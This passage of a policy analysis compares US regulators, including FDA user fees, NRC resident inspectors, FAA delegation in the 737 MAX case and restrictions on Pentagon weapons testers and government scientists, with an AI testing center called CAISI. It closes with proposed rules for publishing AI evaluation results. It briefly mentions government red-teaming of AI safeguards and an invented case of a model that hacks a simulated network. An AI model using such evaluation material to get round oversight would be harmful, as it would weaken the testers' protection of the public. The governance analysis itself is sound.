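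Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing taxpayers' money. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount from ordinary appropriations on drug reviews. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. The rule normally protects public funding, but if Congress cut the budget deeply enough, the FDA could lose its fees too. That nearly happened in the separate fee programme for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. Citeline, a publisher of pharmaceutical news, warned in 2025 that missing the minimum could expose FDA staff to fines or jail.

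Money also does not guarantee that an agency can fill its posts. The 2025 fee calculation included an adjustment for rising workload. The FDA's main drug centre created four reviewer positions to go with it, but had filled only one by the end of the year.

Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) imply that fees across the whole agency rose by 32 per cent between 2021 and 2026, while public funding rose by 4 per cent. Fees now make up just over half of the FDA's $7.07 billion budget. The administration's request for 2027 would raise fees by another 6 per cent and cut public funding by about 3 per cent. A regulator that relies this heavily on fees has to keep those who pay them willing to support the next renewal, even if no individual reviewer ever thinks about it.

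### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They have offices on the site and can walk into the control room without an appointment. The NRC funds them partly through a yearly fee it charges each reactor's operator.

An inspector who is on site every day learns what is normal and can notice when a pump sounds wrong, a repair keeps being postponed or workers seem reluctant to talk. The documents that the company sends to Washington are unlikely to mention these things. In an emergency, the government already has someone in the building who knows the equipment and the people.

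Inspectors risk coming to see the plant's staff as colleagues, so the NRC limits how long they stay at one site. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistent guidance about inspectors' tours of duty and their objectivity.

Two people also cannot be experts in everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while NRC inspectors worked at the site. Resident inspectors therefore need support from specialists who know, for example, how quickly a particular kind of leak corrodes steel.

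The NRC is reducing some of that support. Under changes it made in 2026, resident inspectors will do more targeted inspections, and smaller teams of specialists from its regional offices will visit less often. The agency expects to need less travel and fewer staff. A statement at a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) described the change as a success that would save money. That may be right if the old inspections duplicated each other, but the NRC will also depend more on the ability of the two resident inspectors at each plant.

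The NRC has also decided to phase out its simulated terrorist attacks, which it carried out at every operating plant once every three years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). The group campaigns on nuclear safety and opposes the change. These exercises are the nearest nuclear equivalent to UK AISI's attempts to break through a developer's safeguards.

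### Boeing employees who acted for the government

The FAA has delegated some of its work to industry for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the current system, in which it authorises a unit inside a company such as Boeing. The unit's members, called "authorized representatives" at the time of the 737 MAX, stay on the company's payroll but act for the FAA.

These representatives check designs and test results against federal regulations. The FAA is then supposed to review their work, focus on the riskiest parts and decide whether to certify the aircraft. The system's designers meant the company to handle familiar, low-risk items while government engineers kept anything new or critical to safety.

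Delegation gives the FAA far more expertise than it could afford to employ. An FAA office in Seattle with 45 staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, so there were about 63 representatives for each FAA engineer.

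The approach also had a good safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, although manufacturers were approving most of the certification work on their own aircraft. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of it. An international panel that reviewed the MAX concluded that, with enough FAA involvement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", Reuters reported.

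The FAA's involvement in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX shrank as the project went on. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent.

### What the FAA's engineers did not know

The MAX updated an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, in a different position, made it handle differently in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

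The FAA missed the danger partly because Boeing did not classify MCAS as a significant change. The agency relied on the manufacturer to say which changes mattered, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), an account of the official audit. In 2013 a Boeing representative who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. The House committee found that the plan's purpose was to avoid closer certification checks and extra pilot training.

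Boeing first designed MCAS for an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but during development extended it to lower speeds and made it much more forceful. FAA test pilots knew about the extension in 2016, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told investigators that they did not, according to Courthouse News. Boeing had mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff while playing down its importance.

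The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself. Late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

One crucial assumption concerned how quickly pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, sets out the arithmetic. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three to respond, so the expected movement was

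0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which a pilot should have been able to correct. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice that, and the software could then activate again. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, it did so more than 20 times. The panel could find no studies that supported the four-second figure. Research on airline pilots had found that they often took much longer, even when they expected a problem.

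Boeing had evidence of this. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The company did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. In 2016 a Boeing representative also raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, the two problems central to both crashes, but nobody told the FAA.

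FAA certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, and some of them learned only then how the whole system worked. They concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood it. FAA managers were still reviewing that finding in March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed everyone on board.

### What the inquiries concluded

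The official inquiries agree on most of the facts but differ in what they emphasize. The House committee, whose report Democratic staff wrote, blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had serious weaknesses. The international panel stressed that information about MCAS had reached different groups within the FAA in fragments. It believed that if the technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have demanded further analysis that could have exposed the danger.

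The panel's view suggests that the FAA's engineers lacked information more than skill, but the two shortages are hard to separate. An office with 24 engineers for a company the size of Boeing has little time to ask about items the company calls minor, and the panel doubted that 24 were enough or that they had enough experience. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that the Boeing office was putting few resources into oversight and predicted that audits after certification would rarely catch an unsafe feature.

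In a company survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of Boeing's representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". When the FAA's own specialists objected, their managers sometimes sided with Boeing. The House committee cites disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. More engineers would not have helped in those cases, because managers overruled the FAA engineers who had already seen a problem.

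Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate certain findings on airliners until its own staff have checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it can penalise managers who interfere with them. The law also authorised money for the FAA to hire more specialists.

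These changes address the specific failures well. Under the new rules Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS in full, and FAA staff would have had to examine the four-second assumption. But the employees who act for the government are still paid by the company. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA oversight offices were still short of staff and that pressure on engineers was a problem at several manufacturers. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, its managers' opportunities to retaliate against employees who act for the government.

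The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule that governs new technology in old aircraft designs, the rule under which the FAA certified the MAX.

### Staff cuts since 2025

Since the start of 2025, all five American regulators have lost staff or planned reductions. The NRC's losses are the best documented. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months, including many senior executives and specialists, and that the agency had hired only 59 (Bloomberg Law, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). The NRC began 2025 with roughly 2,800 people, so its workforce shrank by about a sixth, even counting the new hires.

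The cuts reached the inspectors at the plants. In 2025 the NRC listed six senior resident inspectors among staff who had accepted a government offer to go on paid leave before resigning. A hiring freeze made them harder to replace. By June, according to an NRC meeting transcript, each exception needed approval from the agency's top official or its commissioners. FEDweek had reported that a third of the agency's staff could already retire, double the share across the government, so its most experienced people were unusually free to take the offer.

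Officials designed the FDA's mass layoffs of 1 April 2025 to spare product reviewers, but Citeline found that the layoffs affected many staff who were critical to that work. Staff-years spent on medicines still rose from 5,001 in 2024 to 5,153 in 2025. The FDA told industry representatives that the total included people on administrative leave and reflected heavy hiring before the cuts. It expected the total to fall over the following two years, so the number in the table overstates how many people are now at work.

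The FAA dismissed about 400 newer employees in February 2025. NHTSA lost roughly a quarter of its staff in the first half of that year, mostly through resignation offers. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to shrink its supervision division in Washington by roughly 30 per cent, to about 350 people, by the end of 2026.

Industry fees did not protect the FDA or the NRC from any of this. Companies were still paying most of the cost of both agencies' work, but the administration decided how many people the agencies could employ. A fee would therefore solve CAISI's shortage of money, but it would not protect CAISI from the officials who have changed its directors and limited its reports.

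### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference is that an American AI developer does not need the government's permission to release a model, so CAISI has no approval to withhold. A drug company hands over its trial data and waits for months because it cannot sell the drug without approval. An airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft that the FAA has not certified.

If a law required each of the five American developers with testing agreements to pay CAISI $10 million a year, its annual budget would rise from $10 million to $60 million, and the companies would barely notice the cost. If the fee were voluntary, a developer that disliked a finding could stop paying, and CAISI would lose a sixth of its budget. The FDA's fees are safer because companies have to pay them and many products share the cost.

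Resident inspectors at AI companies would also need a legal right to be there. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were the closest thing so far to a resident inspection in AI, but METR was there by invitation.

AI also moves much faster than aviation. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra a week after UK AISI began testing the model. A review lasting even a few months could be out of date before it ended. On-site inspectors therefore suit AI better than a queue of applications, because they can follow a model while the company is still developing it.

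Then there is the lack of agreed standards. Aviation engineers classify failures by how serious they are and set a maximum probability for each class. For a "hazardous" failure of MCAS, the limit was one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. Boeing's analysis reached it by also counting the small chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, which it put at one in a thousand. That left the system itself with a much easier target:

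10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one failure in ten thousand.

The international panel objected that this was not standard practice in the industry. It could make such a precise criticism only because a written standard existed. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable probability that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, or on how to measure it, so a government tester who thinks a model is too dangerous has no equivalent limit to cite. Standards can also make people wrongly confident that a product is safe, since the 737 MAX passed a process that both Boeing and the FAA had followed.

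AI resembles aviation more than medicine in how concentrated its expertise is. Universities and hospitals train many doctors and statisticians who understand clinical trials and have never worked for a drug company. Boeing is the only American company that makes large airliners, so aviation has no such independent supply of people who know how to design them, and frontier AI is in much the same position.

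In one respect, AI oversight already delegates more than the certification of the 737 MAX did. Developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, and the employees who do it have no duty to the government, whereas Boeing's representatives had a formal one. The FAA had 24 engineers to oversee Boeing alone, and expert reviewers doubted that this was enough. CAISI has perhaps 40 specialists to cover all the American developers and foreign models.

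## What happened when other agencies' experts were restricted?

One Pentagon office resembles CAISI more closely than any of these regulators does. Its specialists judge weapons that others have built and tell Congress and the public whether the weapons work. In 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered most of the office's civilian staff removed, and in 2026 the Pentagon put the office's reports behind a login. Canada and two American health agencies have also limited what government scientists could publish or say, and the ocean agency has limited foreign contacts.

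| Restriction | Reason offered | What stopped | Measured effect | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons testers: most civilian posts cut (2025) | Efficiency and faster delivery of weapons | Oversight of about 90 programmes, partly for other reasons | Fewer staff per programme; no faulty weapon traced to the cuts | Partly: from 30 posts back to 45 |
| Weapons testers: reports behind a login (2026) | Adversaries could analyse them with AI | Public links to 25 years of reports | None | Not by mid-August 2026 |
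| Weapons testers: details withheld (2021 report) | Keeping flaws from adversaries | Public details on 22 programmes | None | Yes, after a year |
| Canadian scientists: approval needed for interviews (2007–2015) | One voice for each department | Many interviews | 37% of those surveyed had been kept from answering questions | Yes, in 2015 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: political review of papers (2025) | Compliance with executive orders | A journal for two weeks; some papers | None | Partly |
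| National Cancer Institute: clearance for 23 topics (2025) | None given publicly | Not known | None | Not known |

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because American troops' M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam. The armed services test their own weapons, and the people who run the tests answer to commanders who want the weapons delivered. DOT&E checks that the tests are realistic and gives the Defense Secretary and Congress an independent opinion of the results.

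The office has much stronger legal protection than CAISI. A president who removes the director must tell Congress why, and the director may take concerns to the Defense Secretary without anyone's approval, according to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He wrote in the Pentagon's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of its work was redundant or went beyond what the law required. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also ordered all contractor support to end within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

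Hegseth made the wider case in a speech that November, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A weapon that arrives years late can also cost lives, but his argument depends on testers having caused the delays. Independent assessments have found that the office's testing does not unduly delay programmes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. Hegseth cited an internal study in support of the cuts but did not release it.

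### Were the cuts really 74 and 80 per cent?

In *Warren to Hegseth* (2025), Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the cuts at 74 per cent of the staff and almost 80 per cent of the budget. News reports have since repeated both figures.

The staff figure is about right for civilians, though the exact number depends on who is counted. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported a drop from 118 civilian employees to 30. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a baseline of 126 authorised civilian posts, of which only 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defence official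 described the cut as more than half, but that figure included military staff.

| Starting point | Reduced to | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 126 authorised civilian posts | 30 | 76% |
| 118 civilian employees | 30 | 75% |
| 106 filled civilian posts | 30 | 72% |
| 94 civilian and military staff | 45 | 52% |
| 126 authorised civilian posts, after a partial recovery | 45 | 64% |

The last row is the best guide to the office's later size. By January 2026 the office again had 45 authorised civilian posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

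Hegseth's $300 million figure describes a plan that Congress did not carry out in 2026. It is about 80 per cent of the office's running cost, which CBS News found in budget documents for 2025 to be $377 million. The Pentagon's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) puts the office's actual funding at $348.7 million in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, a cut of less than 4 per cent. For 2027 the administration asked for $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds. Live-fire money, which pays for checking how well vehicles and their crews survive being hit, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million.

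### What the auditors found

The office oversaw 173 weapons programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes left the list because testing had finished or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it compared lists from different dates.

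The Pentagon's testing office now oversees some weapons less closely, including the Army's new rifle, the XM7. It no longer oversees the rifle's operational testing but still oversees its live-fire tests, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*.

The shorter list did not fully make up for the lost staff. GAO's breakdown of posts by subject seems to omit some, since it adds up to 89 in May 2025 rather than 126. Excluding the front office, it shows 72 posts before the cuts and 38 in January 2026. The number of programmes per post therefore rose from about 3.7 to 4.6, or roughly a quarter. Workload probably rose by more than that, because the office had also lost its contractors.

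The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, some in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months, because Hegseth had stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor that managed the database. A government that leaves its records with a contractor can suddenly lose access to them, which is another reason for an AI testing center to keep its own.

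GAO found that the changes had also streamlined some processes. The office rebuilt its cyber team from 5 posts to 9, one short of the original 10, but its land warfare team fell from 19 posts to 4 and recovered only to 5.

The staff warned that weapons with undocumented flaws could now reach troops. GAO's audit did not identify such a weapon, but it ended barely a year after the cuts, a short time in the life of a weapons programme. The staff had just watched colleagues lose their jobs and may have overstated the danger, but the number of posts and the interruption to the database do not depend on their opinions.

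Members of Congress from both parties objected. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he had questions about cuts that "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy". In December 2025 Congress required the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also barred him until the end of September 2027 from shrinking seven of the office's programmes, including the one that tests cyber defences, unless he first explained the change to lawmakers. Four months later the administration proposed the two-thirds budget cut.

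Congress had also ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so as of May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations in June, but it asked whether the law should explicitly cover weapons that the Pentagon buys through a faster process. The office oversaw 15 of the about 110 efforts that used this process.

### Twenty-five years of reports

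After losing most of its staff, DOT&E still sent its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to Congress on 13 March 2026, about six weeks after the legal deadline. Carroll Quade, its acting director, wrote in the introduction that the office had continued its mission.

On 30 July the office removed the public links to all its annual reports since 2000. Defense News reported that readers now needed a Common Access Card, the identity card the Pentagon issues to staff and some contractors, to open the collection. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences.

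Old documents do become more useful to an enemy when software can read thousands of pages and connect a radar problem in one report with a delayed repair in another. But hiding the links was a poor defence. On 17 August the files still opened for anyone who had the exact address, and POGO posted copies. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted the reports had had years to download them. Hiding the links was most likely to keep out reporters and others who had not known beforehand that they would need the reports.

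The argument is stronger for future reports, because adversaries don't have them yet. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those reports would be public. Even for these reports, the Pentagon would need to say which facts become dangerous when combined. Otherwise, officials could use the same reasoning to withhold almost any technical record, including an AI model's test scores.

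If the director's annual report is classified or controlled, the office must also send Congress a version that anyone may read, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out in a letter (Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). That duty alone might not rule out a login, because Congress could still receive its copy. The login is much harder to reconcile with a second law, cited by POGO, which requires the Pentagon to post reports like this one on a public website.

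Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions, including what analysis lay behind the removal, and asked for answers by 26 August. DOT&E had a duty to publish, yet Congress still had to ask where its reports had gone. The case suggests that such a duty might not have been enough to keep CAISI's reports coming.

### Earlier limits on the same reports

The Pentagon had restricted these reports twice before, without large staff cuts at the same time.

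In December 2021 the acting head of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, Raymond O'Toole, announced that some details would appear only in a controlled edition for lawmakers and Pentagon staff. He said the details "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021). The armed services, whose weapons were under test, decided what to withhold.

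Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* (2022) found that the public edition left out details on 22 programmes. The edition described the tests of the Marine Corps' CH-53K helicopter but not how the helicopter performed, although earlier editions had examined problems with its gearbox and rotors. It also omitted performance results for the Army's augmented-reality goggles.

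Lawmakers objected, and the restriction lasted one year. In December 2022 Congress amended the law to require a version without such controls. The next month the office published a single public report, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). Readers learned that most soldiers in a 2022 test of the goggles had at least one symptom such as nausea or eyestrain, and that the goggles had not improved on flaws found in earlier tests.

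That restriction probably did limited damage. Congress received the full edition throughout, and POGO obtained and published it, according to Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems*. Nobody has shown that a service fixed a flaw more slowly because the public could not read about it.

The other restriction may have done even less harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon took the reports off its website. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". But anyone could still ask for a printed copy. Reporters kept writing about the findings, a trade publisher sold electronic access, and watchdog groups posted extracts. By spring 2026, the website again listed every report back to 2000.

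These two episodes suggest that limiting publication does the least harm when the testers keep working, legislators get the full results, and determined outsiders can still find them. CAISI's testers may still be working, but its public reports have no printed edition for outsiders to consult, and members of Congress have had to write letters to find out why the reports stopped.

### Canada's scientists and the press

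Stephen Harper's Conservative government, in office from 2006 to 2015, required many federal scientists to get approval before speaking to journalists. Environment Canada, the environment ministry, adopted its rule in 2007 so that the department would speak with one voice. Approval often came after the reporter's deadline. According to an internal analysis leaked in 2010, media coverage of the department's climate science fell by more than 80 per cent, though a comparison over time cannot separate the rule's effect from that of changes in what editors wanted to print.

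Scientists could usually still publish. In 2011 Kristi Miller, a geneticist at the fisheries department, published research on dying sockeye salmon in the journal *Science*, but officials stopped her from giving interviews about it. Other specialists could still read her paper, but fishermen and voters, who were less likely to read it, lost the chance to hear her explain it.

The best-known evidence is *The Big Chill*, a survey report by the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, the union that represents most federal scientists. The polling company Environics conducted the survey online for the union in June 2013. It invited 15,398 members to take part, and 4,069 (26 per cent) completed the survey.

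| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% |
| They would face censure or retaliation for speaking out about a departmental decision that could harm public health, safety or the environment | 86% |
| Political interference had compromised policy based on evidence | 71% |
| They knew of cases where their department had suppressed information and so misled people | 48% |
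| Someone had prevented them from answering questions from the public or media in the past five years | 37% |
| Someone had asked them to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence because they record what happened to the respondents, while the first three record beliefs and expectations. A scientist can expect retaliation that would never come, though the fear alone may be enough to keep that scientist quiet.

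The union gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation. It does not cover the possibility that scientists with a grievance were keener to reply. If *r* is the share of members who replied, *p* the share of them who reported a problem and *q* the unknown share among those who did not reply, the true figure is

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

For requests to alter information, *r* is 0.264 and *p* is 0.24. If none of the members who did not respond had received such a request (*q* = 0), the true share would be 6 per cent. If all of them had (*q* = 1), it would be 80 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but this range reflects what the survey can establish more fairly than a margin of 1.6 points does. Even at the lowest figure, nearly 1,000 scientists reported being asked to change something for non-scientific reasons, though some of those changes may have been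 trivial.

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government took office in November 2015 and within days announced that federal scientists could speak freely about their work. The union later won contracts that gave its members a right to speak. When it repeated the survey in 2017, 53 per cent of the roughly 3,000 scientists who replied still felt unable to speak freely to the media.

The change of policy probably helped. The fall from 90 to 53 per cent is too large to dismiss, although a different mix of people may have answered, and union members may have been friendlier to a government that had just given them what they asked for. But more than half of the respondents were still wary a year and a half after ministers had told them they could talk. If officials lifted every limit on CAISI, its staff might also take a long time to believe that the limits were gone.

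### The American health agencies

In early 2025 the Trump administration added political reviews at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Managers gave most of the instructions by telephone or in person, as they did at the ocean agency. NPR's *Trump administration restricts CDC research and messaging with layers of oversight* (2025) describes one written instruction. CDC authors were to ask journals to withdraw any submitted paper that conflicted with the president's executive order on gender and could not be changed to comply. If a paper also had authors from outside the CDC, the CDC authors were to ask the journal to remove their own names instead.

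A senior official heard a much broader version of the order on a call with the agency's leaders. In that version, it applied to all papers on any subject, and staff could not submit anything to outside journals for the time being. The memo told staff to ask for approval "if in doubt".

The CDC's journal, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, did not appear for two weeks. It resumed with a study of bird flu, but other research on the same outbreak remained delayed. Doctors and local health officials rely on the journal during outbreaks, so even a short delay can matter, though no one has linked a particular illness to the pause.

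Outsiders limited some of the damage. Alfredo Morabia, who edits the *American Journal of Public Health*, said the journal would not change the text or authors of an article it had already accepted. A government can order its own employees to withdraw their names, but it has less control over an independent journal. A testing center that publishes only on its own website has no outside editor who could refuse such changes.

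An earlier attempt to influence the CDC's journal may have done less harm. Michael Iademarco, who oversaw the journal from 2014 to 2022, told NPR that the first Trump administration had tried to interfere during the pandemic but "never succeeded". Preventing such interference was his job, however, and in 2022 a House subcommittee led by Democrats concluded that political appointees had delayed or altered some of the reports.

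In the spring of 2025, employees of the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, received guidance to flag manuscripts, talks and other communications on 23 subjects, including vaccines, autism, fluoride, peanut allergies and bird flu. A clearance team would review the material and might pass it up to the institute's parent agencies, according to Waldman and Song in *National Cancer Institute employees can't publish information on these topics*.

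Six employees said it was normal to flag a couple of an administration's priorities, but a list this long was unprecedented. The guidance exempted routine science that was uncontroversial and unlikely to attract much attention. A long-serving employee said the communications team had sent the guidance round and the institute's leaders had not discussed it. It may therefore have come from cautious staff rather than a minister.

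Waldman and Song report that researchers feared colleagues would avoid the listed subjects altogether, but they give no count of papers delayed, refused or abandoned. The reason for the list is also unknown, because the institute and the departments above it did not answer Waldman and Song's questions.

### Why the harm is hard to measure

There is good evidence that the limits existed in all these cases, and that in most of them they stopped some communication. Public links disappeared, a journal missed issues, and scientists could not answer reporters. The evidence is much weaker that governments then made worse decisions, or that experts left because of the limits rather than for other reasons.

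The effects of limits on speech are hard to isolate because budget cuts often come at the same time. Layoffs began at the CDC on the day NPR updated its story. Harper's government cut science jobs and tried to close the Experimental Lakes Area, a group of lakes in Ontario where researchers study pollution. If a scientist resigned during such a period, or a department published fewer papers, either the cuts or the speech limits could be the cause.

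The weapons testers' 2021 report makes the effect of restricting publication easier to isolate, because the office restricted what it published but kept most of its staff. A researcher could check whether the services took longer to fix flaws in the 22 affected programmes than in the others. But the services chose what to hide, and they may have hidden the most serious flaws, which would have taken longer to fix anyway. Gross faced the same difficulty with wartime patents, but had the advantage that most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day.

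Suppressed work is also hard to count. Someone could use journals' records to count the papers that CDC authors withdrew, but nobody can count the papers that cancer researchers decided not to start after seeing the list. Interviews and surveys may understate the problem, because people who are afraid to publish may also be afraid to talk, or overstate it, because those who do talk may be the angriest.

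Even a published warning may change nothing. In 2000 DOT&E judged the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, unsuitable for operations, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. The Pentagon kept flying it, and Warren's office says that 64 service members have died in the aircraft, though the flaws the testers found did not necessarily cause all those deaths. The harm from suppressing a finding depends partly on what officials would have done with it, and for most suppressed findings there is no way to know.

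Agencies could at least record the effects of their own cuts. In May 2026, GAO's *Civilian Workforce* called on the Pentagon to do so, after finding that 22 of the Pentagon's 40 components had planned to reduce civilian staff for at least one year between 2023 and 2025. Most of the cuts at the weapons-testing office came after those plans, and the report that Congress ordered on their effects was still missing in May 2026.

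## Which rules would let evaluators speak and still protect secrets?

Usually only a few pages of a report on a dangerous model would help an attacker, so publication rules can withhold those pages and release the rest. Rules can also make publication the default. A CAISI report now stays private until someone approves its release, but under a different rule it would come out unless a named official stopped it.

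### Five rules for publishing test results

The simplest rule is to split every report into a public summary and a classified annex. The summary gives the model's name, the subject of the test, the score, the number of runs and whether the safeguards were on. The annex holds the attack methods, the test questions and anything that came from an intelligence agency. Officials can evade this rule by moving every awkward result into the annex, so that the summary describes a test but omits its outcome. A law could prevent that by listing the facts a summary must contain. Preparing both parts takes staff time, and readers have to trust that the summary matches an annex they cannot see, though congressional staff with security clearances could compare the two.

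Under delayed release, evaluators publish a finding only after a set time, so that someone can fix the problem first. Security researchers already do this with ordinary software, and many give a manufacturer 90 days before they describe a flaw in public. AI has no settled equivalent. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) approved in June would have NIST support norms on when to disclose AI flaws publicly. A developer could evade a delay that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" by never finishing the fix, so the delay needs an end date. During the delay, people go on using the model without knowing it is faulty. Delay also achieves less for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

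A deadline for publication clearance, the official approval that government employees need before they publish, deals with reports that nobody refuses and nobody approves. Suppose that five offices must approve a report, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within a month, independently of the others. The chance that all five answer in time is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent,

so about four reports in ten would be late even if no one objected to them. If silence after 30 days counted as approval, a busy or reluctant office could no longer block a report by doing nothing. Thirty days is not unrealistic, since CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it. An official could still send back a question on day 29 and restart the clock, unless the rule allowed only one extension. The main cost is that a hurried reviewer may let a dangerous detail through, and nobody can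 take it back.

A public register would list every test, with its date, its subject and whether a report had appeared. CAISI could withhold the name of an unreleased model until its launch. When the center announced in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, a register would have shown which ones they were. A register would also make selective publication harder, because outsiders who know that a test took place can draw conclusions from a missing report. Officials could avoid listing a test by calling it "research" or giving the work to an agency the register doesn't cover, such as the NSA. The register would also unfairly harm some developers if their models did well but the reports were withheld for unrelated reasons.

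That is one argument for the fifth rule, which requires a written reason for each withheld report. A named official would state what kind of harm publication could do, whether the conclusion or only the details would cause it, and when someone will review the decision. METR did something similar in November, when it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted its report and said whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Even a bare list of what was withheld can be informative, as the dated index of withheld records in Protect Democracy's lawsuit showed.

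Officials can fill in such a form with only the words "national security", but evaluators would at least know what they had to obey if an order to withhold a report took effect only once it was written and signed. Managers at the ocean agency and the health agencies gave many of their orders aloud, and staff struggled to work out what those orders covered.

Of the five rules, the register takes the fewest resources. The deadline is probably the most powerful, because it changes what happens when nobody decides. Neither helps much without the written reason, which keeps a refusal from looking like a delay.

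### A dangerous finding from discovery to publication

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model and plans to launch it on day 40. On day 1, the testers find that it can take over a well-defended simulated company network in 7 of 10 runs, using a previously unknown flaw in a widely used mail server. The finding and timetable are invented, and no agency works this way now.

| Day | Public | Developer | Congress | Security agencies |
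|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A register entry: one hacking test of an unnamed model | The finding and full logs | Nothing yet | The finding and the mail-server flaw |
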